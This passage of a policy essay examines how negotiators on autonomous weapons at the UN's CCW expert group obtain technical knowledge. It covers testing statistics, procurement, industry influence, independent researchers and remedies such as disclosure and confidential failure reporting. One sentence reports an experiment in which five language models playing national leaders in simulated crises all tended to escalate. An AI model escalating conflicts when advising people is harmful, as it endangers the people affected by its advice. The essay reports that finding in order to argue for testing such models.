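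| Fact needed | Who holds it | Possible route to a delegate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much error rates rise in new terrain or weather, or against decoys | Developer; military test ranges | National delegation; closed meeting at SIPRI or UNIDIR | Military and commercial secrecy |
| Which updates change behaviour enough to need new tests | Software developer | Written submission; technical standard | Legal caution; no invitation |
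| How many tests give how much confidence, and at what price | Statisticians; test laboratories | Academic observers; ICRC | Cost of attending |
| Whether explanations help operators to notice errors | Armed forces; psychologists | Officers on delegations | Secrecy; embarrassment about past mistakes |
| What the munition can record before it destroys itself | Manufacturer | Procurement officials | Commercial secrecy |
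| What an outsider could check | Independent testers; AI researchers | Academic observers | No access to the weapon |

Testers can calculate how many trials a weapon needs. If it misidentifies targets at a rate *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough error-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about 3,000. For a rate below 1 in 100, they need about 300. Delegates who agree only on the word "sufficiently" therefore leave open a tenfold difference in the amount of testing.

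The trials also have to resemble the place where the army will use the weapon. If it misidentifies one vehicle in 50 in the desert, it has a 55% chance of getting through 30 desert trials without an error, and passing thousands of trials in forests doesn't change that. A one-word change discussed at the August session therefore matters in practice. The chair's latest version had dropped "variable" from its description of testing environments. A delegate from Utrecht University, also speaking for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, warned that states could then test in too narrow a range of conditions, and suggested "representative and anticipated" environments instead.

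Simulation makes 3,000 trials affordable, but the results depend on the accuracy of the simulator, which the weapon's manufacturer may also have built. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of such weapons than most states, told the meeting that simulations must reproduce the actual conditions of use. The United Kingdom wanted to require simulations only "when necessary".

Developers and armies have good reasons to hide their test results. An enemy could exploit a known weakness, such as a munition that fails in snow. A company may also worry about competitors, and its lawyers may worry that a written admission of a known fault could end up in court. But a delegate would only need to know how much error rates typically rise in an unfamiliar environment, across several unnamed systems, and tests of civilian models could supply much of that evidence. Secrecy is probably a smaller obstacle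 to learning this than it appears. The larger one may be that nobody has asked a precise question of someone who could answer it.

To meet the duty to explain, a munition might show its operator which part of an image led it to classify a vehicle as a tank, but a convincing explanation of a wrong answer could make the operator trust it more. Finding out whether this happens requires experiments with soldiers, not the expertise of lawyers or software engineers. To help trace what went wrong afterwards, the delegate from Utrecht proposed that states keep operational logs good enough to review how a weapon functioned. The manufacturer of a cheap munition could tell negotiators how much data the munition can transmit through jamming before it explodes.

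With these facts, negotiators could write a more useful rule. It would let a state use the weapon only in types of environment where the state had tested it. The tests would have to show an error rate below a stated figure, at a stated level of confidence, and the state would have to repeat them after any update to the software that identifies or selects targets. The weapon would have to record enough to reconstruct an attack, as far as its communications allowed. Someone with access to the results could then tell whether the state had complied. Engineers could not set the permitted error rate, because it depends on how many mistaken attacks people are prepared to accept. Some states may prefer the vague version because it avoids setting that rate.

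### How knowledge gets into the room

Technical expertise reaches negotiators most directly through their own state's delegation. At another sitting in the same session, according to a second United Nations transcript, Singapore objected to a phrase requiring people to be able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". It gave the example of an air-defence weapon facing a threat that arrives within seconds, when no human could usefully intervene. This was a reasonable technical argument for changing a legal text. But Singapore called its example hypothetical and offered no data, so a delegation without air-defence specialists could not have judged how many weapons the argument applied to. It was also impossible to tell whether the argument came from Singapore's armed forces, a supplier or the diplomats themselves.

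Academics can speak as observers, and the delegate from Utrecht made one of the most detailed contributions to the debate on testing. It was mainly legal, pointing out where other paragraphs already covered predictability and reliability. Observers also had to make their points during the day, because that evening the chair took the paragraph on human control to informal consultations open only to the parties.

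The ICRC has unusual authority on the law, and some of its legal proposals depend on technical judgements. In its working paper, it asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It contrasted these with a civilian bus that had carried soldiers for a while and then returned to civilian use. A sensor may recognise the bus but be unable to detect that its status has changed. AI developers could say whether better sensors or more frequent data would help, which would be useful to know before states accept or reject the restriction.

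UNIDIR and SIPRI make research usable for diplomats. According to UNODA, UNIDIR ran four early-morning workshops during the August session, open to all delegates, where participants applied IHL to realistic scenarios. SIPRI presented its procurement study at the March session together with Canada's defence department. But the study's acknowledgements list interviewees and workshop participants "from governments, think tanks and academia" and none from companies, so even research on how to deal with suppliers seems to have relied mostly on their customers. UNIDIR does involve companies in RAISE and in its planned industry guidelines, although most of those discussions are closed.

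Standards bodies could help with vocabulary. Brazil submitted its paper on the IEEE's standard for robots in 2025, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that it had submitted one with nearly the same title the year before. Shared definitions might have reduced the GGE's confusion over "traceable". However, the December 2025 rolling text does not mention the standard, and delegates would not learn from definitions how often weapons fail.

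The 2025 report *Responsible by Design* offers guidance that also concerns industry. It comes from the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that grew out of the first REAIM summit, and its title refers to considering safety, reliability, accountability and the law from the design stage onwards. This is sensible advice, but it gives companies knowledge from experts, and negotiators also need knowledge from companies.

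### What a buyer can find out

States can get technical information from suppliers more effectively through procurement than at a conference, because a customer can refuse to pay until the supplier hands over its test results. Goussac and Boulanin argue that states should question whether they need a military AI system at all, keep the ability to test suppliers' claims independently, and make clear who is responsible for each purchase decision. States can run these tests with their own staff or hire trusted outside evaluators.

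In November 2025 Britain launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which compares models using the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The ministry developed the platform with Advai, a small company that also belongs to RAISE, so at least one participant in UNIDIR's roundtable has experience testing other companies' models for a defence ministry. In 2022 the Pentagon planned standard contract language on independent testing and on monitoring performance after delivery, though it is unclear how this fits with its later push for speed. Ukraine lets military units buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details of it are public.

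Fast procurement is the main threat to this route. An American programme to field thousands of drones had 18 to 24 months to complete a process that usually takes several years. Goussac and Boulanin found that the public documents of the United States and Britain do not resolve the tension between buying quickly and reviewing thoroughly.

Even good procurement mainly informs the buying government. Goussac and Boulanin therefore want states to discuss procurement internationally and publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test methods. The GGE's clause lacked these figures. The study covers military AI in general, not only autonomous weapons. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries paid for it, which may help explain why it presents responsible buying as compatible with fast buying. Publishing their expectations would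 still expose those ministries to more scrutiny.

States are wary of going further. According to a UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record on the session's last day that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A delegate drafting the rule above would need only summaries of test results.

### Who is heard and who is missing

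Diplomats, lawyers and government defence scientists dominate the discussion. Among companies, negotiators are most likely to hear from Microsoft and the established arms manufacturers. They are much less likely to hear from frontier labs, small suppliers of software components, or the test engineers and ordinary operators who have seen systems fail. As a result, they hear far more about what the law requires than about measured error rates, the effects of updates or how tired soldiers behave.

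The imbalance in expertise between states may matter even more. The United States, Russia and Israel, which resisted binding rules, have large arms industries and extensive experience of using these technologies. Many supporters of a treaty, such as Panama and New Zealand, have neither. When an opponent says that a proposed duty is technically impossible, these supporters may have nobody who can check the claim.

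In *Taming the Lions* (2023), Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs criticised the GGE for failing to deal adequately with the role of companies. They were more concerned with what the rules would require of industry than with whether companies had seats at the Geneva talks. They argued that legal reviews of new weapons should cover the companies that write the algorithms as well as those that assemble the finished weapon. For weapons that keep learning, they argued that states should hold further reviews after deployment and consult the supplier about its data and the software's robustness. If a supplier keeps control of the data, an army may not understand the system it has bought.

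The GGE has adopted part of this. The December 2025 rolling text calls for reviews of significant modifications and for safeguards against a weapon changing its own mission through real-time learning. But it places these duties on states and does not direct them to consult suppliers. Its only reference to commercial interests is a clause that lets states take account of "restrictions on proprietary information" when they exchange experience of legal reviews.

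### Would more companies mean better rules?

The argument for involving more companies has four steps: companies know things that negotiators don't, they will share this knowledge if they take part, negotiators can tell reliable information from special pleading, and negotiators who know more will write better rules.

Companies know more about the software, as Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs point out, but they may know much less about the law. In May 2026, SIPRI researchers Bruun and Goussac reported on the ICRC's blog that references to international humanitarian law were largely absent from the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing and Anthropic. This is weak evidence, since a firm can hire outside lawyers without advertising it, but it is still a good reason not to expect engineers to turn the Geneva Conventions into technical requirements by themselves.

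Bruun and Goussac's larger worry is that governments will rely too much on industry to make weapons "lawful by design". A company can choose the training data and the threshold at which the software classifies an object as a target. With a higher threshold, the software will usually mistake fewer tractors for tanks but miss more real tanks, and an engineer can estimate both numbers. Deciding whether an attack is lawful also requires knowing where the weapon is, who is nearby and what the commander hopes to achieve. Soldiers can therefore still break the law with a well-designed weapon if they use it somewhere its designers did not intend. IHL applies mainly to states, which cannot fulfil their duties by trusting a supplier. Goussac co-wrote both this article and the procurement study, so the agreement between them on independent testing does not count as separate confirmation.

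There is little sign that taking part is enough to make companies share their most useful knowledge. Microsoft's reply to the UN's 2025 consultation did not cover military customers who break its terms. The lawsuits over Anthropic's designation brought out more technical detail, because the company and the trade associations had something to gain from disclosure. A firm attending a conference has no such reason to disclose unless somebody asks it a specific question.

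Conflicts of interest make the third step doubtful. A supplier whose weapon misidentifies one target in 300 would benefit from a limit of one in 100 and lose business under a limit of one in 1,000. Its engineers might sincerely call the stricter limit unrealistic, and they might be right. A large company could also favour a test too expensive for any start-up. Goussac and Boulanin warn that when armies work closely with suppliers, industry may shape what the armies ask for. They also describe companies pressing governments to buy AI faster, including Palantir and Anduril, which told British MPs that AI products take only weeks or months.

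A company with a stake in the outcome can still tell the truth, and courts hear from interested parties every day. Negotiators can use a company's evidence if someone competent and independent can check it. The same caution should apply to evidence from defence ministries, whose scientists may want a weapon as much as its manufacturer does. Their presence on delegations nevertheless attracts far less criticism.

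Better information would improve a rule's wording more than its chances of adoption. A shortage of engineers was not why Russia and the United States blocked treaty negotiations in November 2026. Industry's advice on chemical weapons inspections was useful because governments already wanted a treaty. Knowledge might still narrow some disputes, for example by showing which weapons leave no time for human intervention, and would also make false claims of impossibility riskier. This supports asking companies specific questions and checking their answers, rather than expecting better rules just from having more companies take part.

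### The case for independent researchers

Academic AI researchers could do some of the checking. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that those "best equipped to evaluate system behavior" have too little part in discussions of military AI. As an example of what researchers might add, they propose stricter oversight of any system that depends on machine learning, carries its typical risks and contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a human approves the attack. This test would replace the question of whether a weapon is autonomous, and would cover many decision-support systems that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out. It might also cover a great deal of other software, since a model that only sorts intelligence reports could contribute to such a decision.

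Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to take a leading role in arms-control research, partly because nobody yet knows how to verify limits on AI. This claim is stronger, and the argument for it is less complete. Researchers can invent ways to verify limits, but they have no special skill in persuading rival governments to accept them. Fujimoto and Benz also cite evidence somewhat removed from military practice, including an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises and all tended to escalate. That result is a good reason to test models before they advise a commander, but it does not show how officers would respond to the advice.

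Researchers have interests too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want regulation partly to protect AI research from secrecy rules and travel restrictions, as their title suggests. One of them works at the US Army War College, and Fujimoto and Benz work at an American national laboratory, although both papers carry a note that the views are their own. None of this discredits them, but a Russian or Chinese delegate might not consider them independent. Researchers without such ties usually have no access to the weapons. They are best placed to design tests, study failures in public models and identify which company claims need more evidence. They would need help from people who have served in the military to address how armies use these systems.

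### Possible remedies

Organisers could start by asking everyone who briefs delegates or contributes to a draft to disclose their employer, funders and defence contracts. This would cost very little. A delegate who was told that a strict test was impractical could then see whether the speaker sold a product that might fail it. But disclosure would not show whether an interest had distorted the advice, and firms that now contribute anonymously might stop contributing.

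A confidential technical panel could help keep technology companies involved in the negotiations. Since 1976, American pilots have reported safety problems in confidence to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before publishing the reports. UNIDIR or a similar body could collect reports of military AI failures in the same way and give delegates a summary by type of failure. Pilots who report an unintentional mistake get some protection from penalties, and companies would probably want something comparable. Companies would also choose which failures to report, and delegates would have to trust a summary they could not check. Rival governments might not even agree on who should sit on the panel.

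States that want better advice could also pay for it. Five independent experts at $200,000 a year each would cost $2 million for the GGE's next two years. They could answer questions from any delegation, which would most help those without defence scientists of their own. But people who understand both AI and weapons are scarce, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. The experts might also hesitate to offend whoever paid them. Several governments could reduce that risk by sharing the cost, but if all of them belonged to NATO, other states would have reason to be suspicious.

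Defence ministries would have to use their contracts to give these experts access to test results, because money alone would not provide it. A ministry could require suppliers to let cleared evaluators see the results and publish averages across several products. It could also publish its own test requirements, as Goussac and Boulanin recommend, so that other states could copy or criticise them. Suppliers might then tune their systems to pass the published tests, and a weapon tuned this way can do well in temperate Europe but fail in the tropics. To prevent this, the ministry would have to keep some test conditions secret, and outsiders would again have to take part of the result on trust.
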